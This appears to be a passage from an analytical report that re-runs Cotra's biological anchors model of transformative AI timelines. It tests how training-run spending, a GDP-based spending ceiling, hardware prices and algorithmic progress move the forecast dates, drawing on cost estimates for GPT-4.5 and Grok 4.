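The tournament's figure for algorithms came from image classification, a narrow task on which Cotra expected unusually fast progress. Hadshar therefore lengthened the halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years and found that the model's outputs barely changed. This is because algorithms reach the thousandfold limit decades before the median year at either rate, in about 2052 instead of 2041, so the total gain from algorithms by the median year is the same.

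With the same limit in place, changing only the spending figures delays the median by about 19 years instead of 13, and changing only the hardware halving time delays it by about 11 years instead of 7. Spending still has the larger effect, which matches Hadshar's ranking.

### The same forecasts in a different model

A second test suggests that spending growth is also important outside the biological anchors model. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar put the tournament's figures into a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. It resembles Cotra's model but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of from the brain and evolution. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a network's performance and the compute used to train it.

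Epoch AI's default was for spending on the largest training run to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%. With the superforecasters' figures, the model's median moved from 2036 to 2065, and its probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38%. The experts' figures gave a median of 2052. Spending growth was again the largest cause of the difference, but algorithmic progress was nearly as large, because the tournament's forecast of it was slower than Epoch AI's default, though faster than Cotra's.

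Both tests use the same spending forecasts, so they are not independent evidence about how fast spending will grow. They do show that replacing rapid spending growth with growth not much faster than the economy's can move a median by decades.

### Hadshar's own estimates

Hadshar herself did not believe the tournament's spending figures. In a personal follow-up, she chose $650 million for the largest run by 2025, which she called a somewhat arbitrary midpoint between Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million and central estimate of $1 billion. She assumed the cost would double every three years. Cotra's derivation assumes that a company can see a transformative model within reach, and Hadshar thought this gave an upper bound on the incentive to spend, not a median.

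She made a similar objection to the ceiling. A run at 1% of GDP would require either a national effort on the scale of Apollo or a company with an extraordinary share of the country's wealth. She thought both were possible but said her median guess for the limit would be lower. Her exercise did not test a lower ceiling because it covered only inputs that the tournament had asked about.

With her inputs, the model gave about a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2050, above Cotra's 46%, even though she was more cautious about spending. In the reconstruction, her spending figures alone delay the median by less than a year. Her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025, about 15 times Cotra's original figure, moves the median five years earlier, and she also assumed faster algorithmic progress.

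On Hadshar's schedule, spending would not reach 1% of GDP until about 2054. If hardware and algorithms follow Cotra's defaults, raising the ceiling has no effect on the median, and lowering it to 0.3% moves the median about a year and a half later. Hadshar did not adopt the 53% as her own forecast because she had not formed a view on the requirement distribution.

### How the spending forecasts fared

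The tournament's spending forecast for 2024 was already too low in 2022, the year the superforecasters made it. Their median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated at the time that OpenAI had spent about $50 million during 2022 on compute to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The superforecasters had some excuse, since the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4.

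In their written arguments, many forecasters reached low figures by taking the current cost of a large run and applying a modest multiplier. One team wrote that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google or expected a shortage of text to keep models small. Some also argued that the most expensive runs might stay unpublished, although the question counted such runs and Cotra had taken them as a reason to expect higher costs. The forecasters with higher figures reasoned as Cotra had, from company budgets and past megaprojects, and expected spending to rise quickly towards those levels.

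The tournament's forecast for 2030 looks even worse. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the largest models of that year would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue. A single run would cost less than the data centres it uses, because it uses them for only part of their life, but the tournament's median of $100 million is less than a thousandth of the projected investment.

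The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more generally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

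These errors undermine 2090 as a forecast, because it depends on a starting cost that was out of date when the test began. They affect the finding about sensitivity much less, because changing the doubling time of spending would still move the median by seven years if the largest run in 2025 cost exactly the $1 billion that Cotra expected.

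## How does training-run spending in 2024–2026 compare with the model's schedule?

Developers spent far more on their largest training runs than the superforecasters expected, but probably less than Cotra assumed. The most expensive run with a public estimate produced xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 and cost about $400 million in 2020 dollars. Cotra's schedule has $1 billion for 2025 and $1.4 billion for 2026. The comparison depends on how one counts the cost of a run, and it is weak evidence about 2026 because outsiders know almost nothing about how the leading companies trained their newest models.

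### The largest known runs

The best-documented large training run of 2024 is GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated the run's cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly rent of a chip. The chips were H100s, Nvidia's main AI processor at the time, and the estimate of their number relies partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

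| | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which multiply to $390 million. If the three errors are independent, the 80% range for the total is roughly $200 million to $750 million. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, expected at the time that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4.5 would have cost that much only if all three quantities were near the top of their ranges.

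Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which at about $2 an hour puts the cost at $490 million. A second calculation, which adds the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run, also gives $490 million. Their agreement is only limited support for that figure, because both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI.

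No comparable estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was still Grok 4.

| Year | Largest documented run | Cost at the time | In 2020 dollars | Cotra's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | $390 million | $320 million | – |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| 2026 | none known | – | – | $1.4 billion |

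The conversion assumes that American consumer prices were 21% higher in 2024 than in 2020, and 24% higher in 2025. On these figures, spending in 2025 was 1.3 doublings below the schedule. The true gap may be smaller, because Cotra's input covers unpublished runs, which the table cannot include.

The largest run kept up with the model's schedule in compute. Cotra's defaults give a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the cost and compute estimates for Grok 4 are both right, a dollar bought about three times as much compute as Cotra had assumed. Lowering the spending input to $400 million without changing the hardware price would therefore give 2025 less compute than a developer actually used.

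### Which cost belongs in the model

A company that trains a model on its own chips keeps them afterwards, so an amortised cost includes only the value the chips lose during the run, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear, so a three-month run uses up about 8% of the purchase price. A second method multiplies the chip-hours by the rent a cloud company would charge. This gave costs about twice as high on average, partly because developers who own their chips or have private deals pay less than the public price. A third method counts the full purchase price of the cluster.

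| Way of counting | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Cloud rental | about $80 million, at the average ratio |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

The choice changes the cost of GPT-4 by a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings. At Cotra's rate of one doubling every two years, that is almost nine years of spending growth.

Cotra's model multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar, so its spending input has to be an amortised or rental cost. If a developer runs the same cluster for twice as long, the FLOP and the rent both double, but the purchase price stays the same. Converting a purchase price into compute therefore requires the length of the run, which, as Astral Codex Ten points out, Cotra's model leaves out. Entering the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware would give 10 to 20 times the compute OpenAI used.

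The choice between rental and amortised cost matters less. The two agree for Grok 4, and their twofold difference for GPT-4 is small compared with the uncertainty about the compute requirement. Rental prices also add some noise. They rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so an identical run would have cost more without using more compute.

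### How fast the cost of a run has grown

In Cotra's schedule, spending grows fourfold a year until 2025 and 1.4-fold a year after that. The measured rate lies between the two. Cottier and colleagues looked at 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and found that the amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental costs and purchase costs both grew 2.5-fold a year, so the choice of accounting method hardly affects the growth rate, although it changes the level of spending a great deal.

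Astral Codex Ten judged Cotra "pretty close" on companies' willingness to spend. That seems fair for the cost of single runs in 2025, when her forecast was off by a factor of 2.5. It is harder to defend for her later growth rate of 1.4-fold, which is well below the bottom of the measured interval.

More recent evidence is thin, and the growth rate depends on the end date chosen. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the amortised cost of the most expensive run grew about 2.9-fold a year. The rental cost grew about 2.2-fold a year, because GPT-4's starting figure is higher on that measure. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the record training cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, which works out at 2.0-fold a year. This rate is lower because no known run set a new record in the last year.

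That flat year could mean that the largest runs stopped growing, or that companies stopped revealing enough for anyone to estimate the runs' size. The second explanation is more likely because total compute budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

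Most of this money does not pay for the run that produces a released model. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of it went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The estimated share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Each company's estimate covers a single period of about a year, so these figures don't show whether the share spent on experiments has risen since 2024.

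Serving users doesn't seem to have crowded out training, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that customers accounted for at most 44% of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Between those periods, spending on training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Anthropic could have used that increase to pay for much larger final runs, though the filing does not show whether it did.

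Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, as part of the final run. It uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training because the model spends much of the time generating answers. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning therefore costs more per FLOP, and estimates that infer cost from compute will be too low if they ignore this.

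A better reason to expect some slowing is that part of the rise in cost came from longer runs, and runs probably won't keep lengthening. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Frontier runs should reach that length around 2027. Dividing Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-fold annual growth in cost by 1.4 leaves growth of 1.7-fold a year, unless developers make up the difference with bigger clusters.

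### Why investment above 1% of GDP does not breach the ceiling

The largest American cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). That is more than 2% of American GDP, but Cotra's ceiling of 1% applies to a single training run, and the largest known run cost about 1/600 of that ceiling.

| Spending | Amount | Share of a $30 trillion GDP |
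|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure, all companies, annual rate in 2026 | nearly $1 trillion | 3% |
| OpenAI's planned compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.17% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2025 | $16 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| Grok 4's training run, 2025 | $490 million | 0.002% |

Capital expenditure buys equipment that lasts for years, and Axios notes that some of it pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. Renting the whole site to train one model for nine months, the longest run that makes economic sense, would cost about $9 billion at $2 per chip-hour, or about a quarter of what the site cost.

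Most of the equipment also does other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts used much of the rest. Within a frontier developer, final training runs share the compute with customers and experiments.

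Using the $700 billion as the cost of the largest run would therefore give a badly wrong answer. At Cotra's hardware prices, $700 billion would buy about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, nearly 600 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Cotra's assumption that a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run gives a more useful comparison between the two scales. By that ratio, Grok 4's project would have cost $1 billion to $5 billion. Cottier and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 and similar models support the ratio. They estimate that all the compute for developing a model costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run, and that staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost. Together, these estimates imply that a project costs roughly 2 to 8 times as much as its final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than 10 times as much on R&D compute as on its final runs, even excluding salaries, but that budget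 also paid for research towards later models.

If the whole $700 billion were a single project, the ratio would give a final run of $70 billion to $350 billion. That is 0.2% to 1.2% of GDP, so the run would probably still be below the ceiling. The investment boom is relevant to whether a run costing 1% of GDP is conceivable, because it shows that companies can raise sums on this scale for AI, but it is not evidence that anyone has spent that much on one model.

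### Low, central and high cases

The cost of the largest training run in 2025 and how fast that cost grows afterwards are both uncertain enough to need a range. All amounts are in 2020 dollars, and the growth rates apply from 2025 until spending nears the ceiling.

| Case | Cost in 2025 | Growth a year | Doubling time | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $300 million | 1.4-fold | 2 years | $420 million | $1.7 billion |
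| Central | $400 million | 2-fold | 1 year | $800 million | $13 billion |
| High | $1 billion | 2.4-fold | 9.5 months | $2.4 billion | $80 billion |
| Cotra's schedule | $1 billion | 1.4-fold | 2 years | $1.4 billion | $5.7 billion |

The low case assumes that Epoch AI overestimated Grok 4's chip-hours and that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost closer to what GPT-4.5 did. It also assumes that the lack of a new record since Grok 4 partly reflects a real slowdown, with companies now gaining more from experiments and reinforcement learning than from a larger final run, so it keeps Cotra's doubling time.

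The central case uses the Grok 4 estimate without adjustment. Its assumed growth rate matches the tenfold rise between GPT-4 and mid-2026. This rate is slightly above the 1.7-fold growth that remains after removing the effect of longer runs, to allow for developers buying some extra chips instead of lengthening runs.

The high case supposes that some company spent $1 billion on a run in 2025 without outsiders finding out. Judging by OpenAI's budget, this is possible but not especially likely. If two-thirds of its $16 billion budget for 2025 went to R&D, a tenth of that went to final runs, and four-fifths of the spending on final runs went to the largest one, that run cost about $690 million in 2020 dollars. The same shares of the 2026 budget give about $2 billion, close to the high case for that year. Spending in the high case then keeps growing at the rate Cottier and colleagues measured,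 2.4-fold a year.

The three paths are close to the independent scenarios in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects that buying the hardware for the largest run in 2030 will cost $30 billion in a conservative scenario, $200 billion in a median one and $1 trillion in an aggressive one. If a run costs a tenth as much as its cluster, those runs would cost $3 billion, $20 billion and $100 billion, slightly more than in the three paths. Inflation since 2020 explains part of the difference. A nine-month run would cost more than a tenth as much as its cluster, so the three paths would be too low if runs lasted that long.

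Growth at the central or high rate can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their combined compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply, and that sustaining the recent pace would then require AI to transform the economy. The largest run has more room to grow than a developer's total budget. A company that now gives a tenth of its R&D compute to final runs could make them several times bigger by running fewer experiments, even if its budget did not grow.

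## How far do the dates move when the schedule is matched to observed spending?

If the largest training run costs $400 million in 2025 and the cost doubles every year, as in the central case, spending reaches 1% of GDP in about 2035 instead of 2042. The median arrival date stays at 2052. The probability of arrival by 2030 rises from 8% to just under 10%, and the probability by 2040 rises from 26% to 28%. The biggest change is in the mid-2030s, where the probability of arrival by 2036 rises from 18% to 23%.

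These results, like all the others that match spending to observation, come from the reconstruction's calculations. The calculations change only the spending inputs and keep Cotra's defaults for hardware prices and algorithms. The central case starts with less compute than developers had in 2025, because a dollar bought more compute that year than those defaults assume.

### The central case, step by step

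One percent of GDP in 2025 is $250 billion, which is 625 times $400 million, or 9.29 doublings. Spending doubles once a year and the ceiling rises by 0.043 doublings a year, so spending gains on the ceiling by 0.957 doublings a year:

years from 2025 to saturation = 9.29 ÷ 0.957 = 9.7

In the central case, spending reaches the ceiling late in 2034, when the largest run costs about $330 billion. Cotra's schedule reaches the same ceiling in 2042, and from then on the two schedules allow the same run each year. The median date is ten years after that, so it can't move, even though a developer in the central case would have trained much larger models in the 2030s than under Cotra's schedule.

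Before 2042 the two schedules differ, and the gap first grows and then shrinks.

| Year | Largest run, Cotra's schedule | Largest run, central case | Lead of the central case | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | −1.1 years | −1 point |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $13 billion | 1.0 years | +1.6 points |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $336 billion | 2.8 years | +5 points |
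| 2036 | $45 billion | $346 billion | 2.4 years | +5 points |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $390 billion | 0.9 years | +2 points |
| 2045 | $452 billion | $452 billion | none | none |

Spending in the central case stays below Cotra's schedule until the middle of 2027. By 2030 its largest run costs 2.3 times as much as hers, or 1.2 doublings more, which is a lead of about one year at the baseline's rate of progress. The baseline probability rises by about 1.6 percentage points a year in the early 2030s, so this lead raises the 2030 probability only slightly.

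Percentiles of the arrival date show the same pattern. The central case moves the 10th percentile from 2031 to 2030 and the 20th by almost three years, from 2037 to 2034. It hardly moves the 30th percentile, which is 2042 in the baseline.

If spending in both schedules levels off gradually near the ceiling instead of abruptly at it, the central case adds about 3 points by 2040 instead of 2, because spending on Cotra's schedule would still be well short of the ceiling that year. The median doesn't change noticeably.

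### Higher ceilings on the faster schedule

On Cotra's schedule, raising the ceiling above 1% doesn't affect the probability by 2040. In the central case, however, spending reaches 1% in 2035, which leaves five years for a higher ceiling to affect that probability.

With a ceiling of 3% of GDP, spending keeps doubling until 2036, and the largest run in 2040 costs about $1.2 trillion. That is 6.5 times the cost on Cotra's schedule, or 2.7 doublings, equivalent to 2.2 years of progress. The probability of transformative AI by 2040 rises by about 4 points, to 30%, and the median date moves to 2050.

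With a ceiling of 10%, the largest run in 2040 costs $3.9 trillion, which is 4.4 doublings more than on Cotra's schedule. Converting the doublings into years takes two steps, because growth in the baseline's effective compute slows in 2042. The first 3.0 doublings are worth 2.4 years, and the other 1.4 are worth 1.9 years at the slower rate. The total of 4.3 years raises the probability of transformative AI by 2040 about 9 points, to 35%. The median date is 2048.

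Both medians are the same as on Cotra's schedule, but the probabilities by 2040 are higher. The ceiling therefore matters more for anyone who accepts the observed growth in spending, at least in forecasts of the late 2030s and the 2040s.

Ceilings above 10% of GDP also start to affect the median when the schedule is matched to observed spending. On Cotra's schedule, raising the ceiling beyond 7% could not make the median any earlier. In the central case of the matched schedule, spending would pass 7% of GDP in 2038 and 100% by early 2042. Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had warned that the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed American GDP around the mid-2030s. He told Fortune (2024) that to justify spending even 1% of GDP on a single run, "the capabilities need to be quite good".

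A ceiling of 100% of GDP would put the median at 2043 and the probability by 2040 at 39%. A country can't spend its whole output on one computation, so nobody proposes this as a forecast, but it shows that raising the ceiling can bring the median forward by at most nine years in the central case, compared with three and a half on Cotra's schedule. The faster spending grows, the more the model relies on the ceiling to keep the largest run within what an economy could pay for.

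### Lower ceilings, and dates that move in opposite directions

The historical precedents support a ceiling below 1% of GDP more than one above it. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, and NASA received about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme. Today those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that investing $244 billion a year for three years would allow a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

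That run would cost much less than the investment behind it. At the rate of depreciation that Cottier and colleagues assume, 100 days of use lowers the value of the $732 billion purchase by about 9%, so the run would cost roughly $60 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. A nine-month run, about the longest worth doing, would cost $160 billion, or 0.5% of GDP.

Even three years of investment at Apollo's peak rate, all of it spent on hardware, would not pay for a training run at Cotra's ceiling. In the reconstruction, the median is 2053 with a ceiling of 0.5% and 2055 with a ceiling of 0.2%. But a private company might use a cluster it had built for other purposes, and a government might spend more than it did on Apollo if it expected AI to transform the economy.

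With fast spending growth and a ceiling of only 0.1% of GDP, the central case's probability by 2030 still rises by 1.6 points, because that year's $13 billion run costs 0.04% of GDP, which is below the ceiling. But the probability by 2040 falls by about 4 points, to 22%, and the median moves later, to 2056.

The forecast moves in both directions because the two changes to the spending schedule take effect at different times. Faster growth makes large runs affordable sooner, which matters from 2027 onwards. The low ceiling stops that growth in 2031, when the largest run costs about $30 billion. Cotra's schedule is far below that level in 2031 but keeps climbing and passes it in 2035. Until then, a developer in the central case can afford a larger run than Cotra expected, and after that only a smaller one.

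The median moves four years later, but arrival before 2035 becomes slightly more likely, so comparing medians alone would mislead somebody preparing for early arrival. Similarly, a ceiling of 0.3% raises the probability of arrival by 2036 by two points over the baseline and moves the median two years later.

### Slower growth, or none

The low case starts at $300 million in 2025 and keeps Cotra's two-year doubling time. In a 2022 update that Hadshar quotes, Cotra herself wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely after technology shares fell.

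Estimating the probability by 2030 for this case requires the early part of the model's curve, but the published values for the default settings start in 2030. Hadshar's runs with the tournament's figures help with the estimate. The superforecasters' aggressive inputs imply 2.1 doublings less effective compute in 2030 than Cotra's defaults, and the model's probability drops from 8% to 6%. Their median inputs imply 5.3 doublings less than the defaults, and the probability is 3%. Both runs suggest a loss of just under one percentage point per doubling.

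The low case is 1.7 doublings behind Cotra's schedule, so its probability of transformative AI by 2030 is about 6%. By 2040 the same gap amounts to a delay of 1.4 years, which lowers the probability by about 3 points, to 23%. The median stays at 2052 because spending still reaches the ceiling before then, in 2046.

The cost of the largest run could also stop growing. Hadshar reports that some tournament teams thought this plausible even if companies kept spending more on AI overall, because future systems might be modular, with many smaller training experiments producing parts that work together. Others pointed out that experiments lasting more than a few months seem unwise, which could limit what any single one costs. Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute*, an older policy brief, that the growth in training compute couldn't last and might already have begun to slow, partly because training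 was so expensive. The largest runs have become much more expensive since then, so this argument has held up poorly on timing, but it could still be right about the eventual outcome.

Suppose the cost of the largest run rises to $800 million in 2026, as in the central case, and then stays there. By 2030 the largest run is 2.8 doublings below Cotra's schedule, and the probability is about 5%. By 2040 the run is 7.8 doublings below, a lag of more than six years, and the probability is 14%.

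Without growth in spending, effective compute doubles 0.73 times a year and does not reach until 2065 the level at which the model gives a 50% probability of transformative AI. If the medium-horizon anchor's limit on algorithmic progress is included, only cheaper hardware increases effective compute after about 2055, and the median moves to about 2073.

If spending stayed at $800 million for sixteen years, until 2042, and then doubled every year, it would still reach 1% of GDP by 2052. This temporary stop would leave the median the same as in the baseline, but it would lower the probability of transformative AI by 2040 by 12 percentage points.

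### The cases side by side

All the rows except the first come from the reconstruction. The first repeats Cotra's default forecast, with the reconstruction's saturation date.

| Spending case | Ceiling | Saturation date | Median arrival date | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's schedule | 1% | 2042 | 2052 | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| Low: $300 million, doubling every 2 years | 1% | 2046 | 2052 | 6% | 16% | 23% |
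| Central: $400 million, doubling every year | 1% | 2035 | 2052 | 10% | 23% | 28% |
| High: $1 billion, growing 2.4-fold a year | 1% | 2032 | 2052 | 13% | 23% | 28% |
| Central | 0.1% | 2031 | 2056 | 10% | 17–18% | 22% |
| Central | 0.3% | 2033 | 2054 | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Central | 3% | 2036 | 2050 | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Central | 10% | 2038 | 2048 | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| No growth after 2026 | 1% | never | 2065–2073 | 5% | 10% | 14% |

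The early probabilities depend on when spending reaches its ceiling, and the later dates on how high that ceiling is. In the cases where spending reaches a 1% ceiling, it does so between 2032 and 2046. Across these cases, the probability by 2030 ranges from 6% to 13% and is highest when spending reaches the ceiling earliest, but the median is always 2052. In the central cases, the probability by 2030 stays the same while the median ranges from 2048 to 2056.

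The probability in a year before saturation depends on spending in that year, which can differ between two schedules that saturate on the same date. The effect on the probability is usually small. A schedule that started at $1 billion in 2025 and reached 1% of GDP at the same time as the central case would have a $20 billion run in 2030 instead of a $13 billion one. That would add less than one percentage point to the probability by 2030.

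Whether a year is early or late depends on the saturation date, so the same year can be early on one schedule and late on another. On Cotra's schedule, 2040 comes before saturation, so the probability by that year depends on how fast spending grows. In the central case, 2040 comes after saturation, so faster growth adds nothing and the high case gives the same 28%. Moving the ceiling from 0.1% to 10% changes this probability by 13 points in the central case, compared with 4 points on Cotra's schedule.

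### What three years of data can settle

The observed runs give only a rough estimate of the saturation date, because they cover a small part of the distance to the ceiling. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the amortised cost of the most expensive run grew by about 3.6 doublings. Reaching 1% of GDP would take another 9.3.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate. Spending that starts at $400 million reaches the ceiling in 2045 if it grows 1.4-fold a year, in 2038 at 1.7-fold, in 2035 at 2-fold and in 2033 at 2.4-fold. The starting level matters less. Even if a company secretly spent $1 billion on a run in 2025, the central case would reach the ceiling less than a year and a half earlier.

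An earlier paper from Epoch AI, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, had the same difficulty forecasting when the largest training run would cost more than 1% of American GDP, then $233 billion. It followed Cotra in treating that amount as an important threshold. Across all the systems in its data, which ended in July 2022, costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Among large-scale systems since 2015, they grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

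Starting from a $400 million run in 2025, growth rates within the interval for large-scale systems bring spending to the ceiling between 2032 and 2057. Across that range, the probability by 2040 varies from 20% to 28%, but the median moves only from 2052 to 2053, because even at the slow end spending gets most of the way to the ceiling by then. Later data on large runs favour the fast end, but the comparison shows how much the answer depends on which systems and years one includes.

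Uncertainty about growth also has a lopsided effect on the probability by 2040. Any growth rate above about 1.6-fold a year gives 28%, because spending reaches the ceiling by that year, but slower growth can make the probability much lower. Weighting the central case at one half and the low and high cases at a quarter each gives about 27%, barely above Cotra's 26%, even though the central estimate of growth is far faster than hers. The same weights give just under 10% for 2030.

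The data contain even less information about the ceiling. Grok 4 cost about one-sixtieth as much as the lowest ceiling in the table allows. If spending slows abruptly when it reaches the ceiling, ceilings of 0.1% and 10% fit every run so far equally well, and in the central case they will until 2031.

A gradual slowdown would give only a little warning of the ceiling. On a logistic path, spending in the central case would grow 1.92-fold a year in 2026 with a ceiling of 0.1%, and 1.99-fold with a ceiling of 1%. That difference is too small to detect, because it is far smaller than the uncertainty in Cottier and colleagues' estimate of past growth. By 2031 the rates would be about 1.5-fold and 1.9-fold. That gap would be easier to see, but an outsider might still mistake a low ceiling for a shortage of chips or a temporary loss of interest in larger models.

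Until then, the choice of a ceiling has to rest on precedents and judgments about what AI will be worth. Hadshar records an argument from the tournament that precedents may be a poor guide, because AI could change the economy enough to raise the limit arbitrarily high. The reconstruction leaves out this possibility, since its GDP grows by 3% a year no matter how capable the models become.

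## How much do hardware prices and algorithmic progress move the same dates?

Hardware and algorithms keep improving in Cotra's model long after spending reaches the ceiling, so an error in either trend has more time to build up before the median date. In the reconstruction, plausible changes to the hardware trend put the median between 2047 and 2059. If algorithms improve as fast as recent measurements suggest, the median moves from 2052 by at most two years, because the model limits the total gain from better algorithms. Without that limit, the median moves to about 2037.

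These results change one input at a time and keep Cotra's original spending schedule, including the 1% ceiling.

### The price of compute in 2025

Cotra's original figure for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. In 2022 she raised it almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Hadshar lists her three reasons. The original estimate used Nvidia's V100 chip, but its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful. It also used public rental prices, which are two to three times what large companies pay. And it assumed that training runs use a third of a chip's peak speed, which developers had since raised to about half. Using the middle of each range, the three corrections together raise the figure about ninefold.

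Effective compute grows by 0.776 doublings a year around the median date, so the 9.5-fold correction, which is 3.25 doublings, brings the median forward by 4.2 years, to about 2048. Raising the ceiling tenfold has almost the same effect on the median, but it has no effect until spending reaches the old ceiling, whereas cheaper compute helps straight away. The correction raises the cumulative probability for 2030 from 8% to 12% and for 2040 from 26% to 32%.

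xAI's apparent spending on Grok 4 supports only part of this correction. The run seems to have got about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is three times Cotra's original figure but only a third of her corrected one. To match the corrected figure, an H100 chip would have needed to cost about 66 cents an hour instead of $2. With the Grok 4 figure, the forecast's median is 2050, and the probabilities are 10% by 2030 and 29% by 2040.

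Cheaper compute made up for the lower-than-expected spending on Grok 4, but the two errors don't cancel at the forecast's median date. Spending reaches the same ceiling whether it starts at $400 million or $1 billion. But if a dollar buys three times as much compute as forecast in 2025, and prices then fall at the forecast rate, it still buys three times as much as forecast in 2050.

### How fast prices fall

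Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years is a compromise between the trends of two periods. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critical post, quotes her reasons at length. Moore's law, a doubling every year or two, described progress reasonably well until the mid-2000s. From about 2008 to 2018, FLOP per dollar took three to four years to double. Cotra thought the more recent trend was more informative, but she didn't want to project one slow decade over a period several times as long. The A100 also looked like a return to a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

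The post argues that Cotra was too optimistic about hardware prices, and that a halving time of three to four years, or longer, is more reasonable. Its author gave only a 20% chance that the price decline would robustly speed up over the next 20 years and then keep that pace for another 30.

So far the price of computation has fallen faster than either of them expected. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, the price of a given amount of computation halves every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3 years across the interval). Comparing only the first quarter of 2023 with the end of 2025 gives slower growth of about 40% a year, or a halving time of just over two years. Newer chips cost more than older ones, but their performance has risen faster than their price.

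| Halving time of the price of compute | Basis | Median arrival date | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 years | Forecasting tournament | 2059 | 7% | 22% |
| 3.5 years | Middle of the 2008–2018 range | 2057 | 7–8% | 23% |
| 2.5 years | Cotra's default | 2052 | 8% | 26% |
| 2 years | Close to the 2023–2025 endpoints | 2049 | 9% | 28% |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI's fitted trend, 2023–2025 | 2047 | 9% | 30% |

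By 2030, even the fastest trend in the table has added less than one doubling to the baseline, so the early probabilities barely change.

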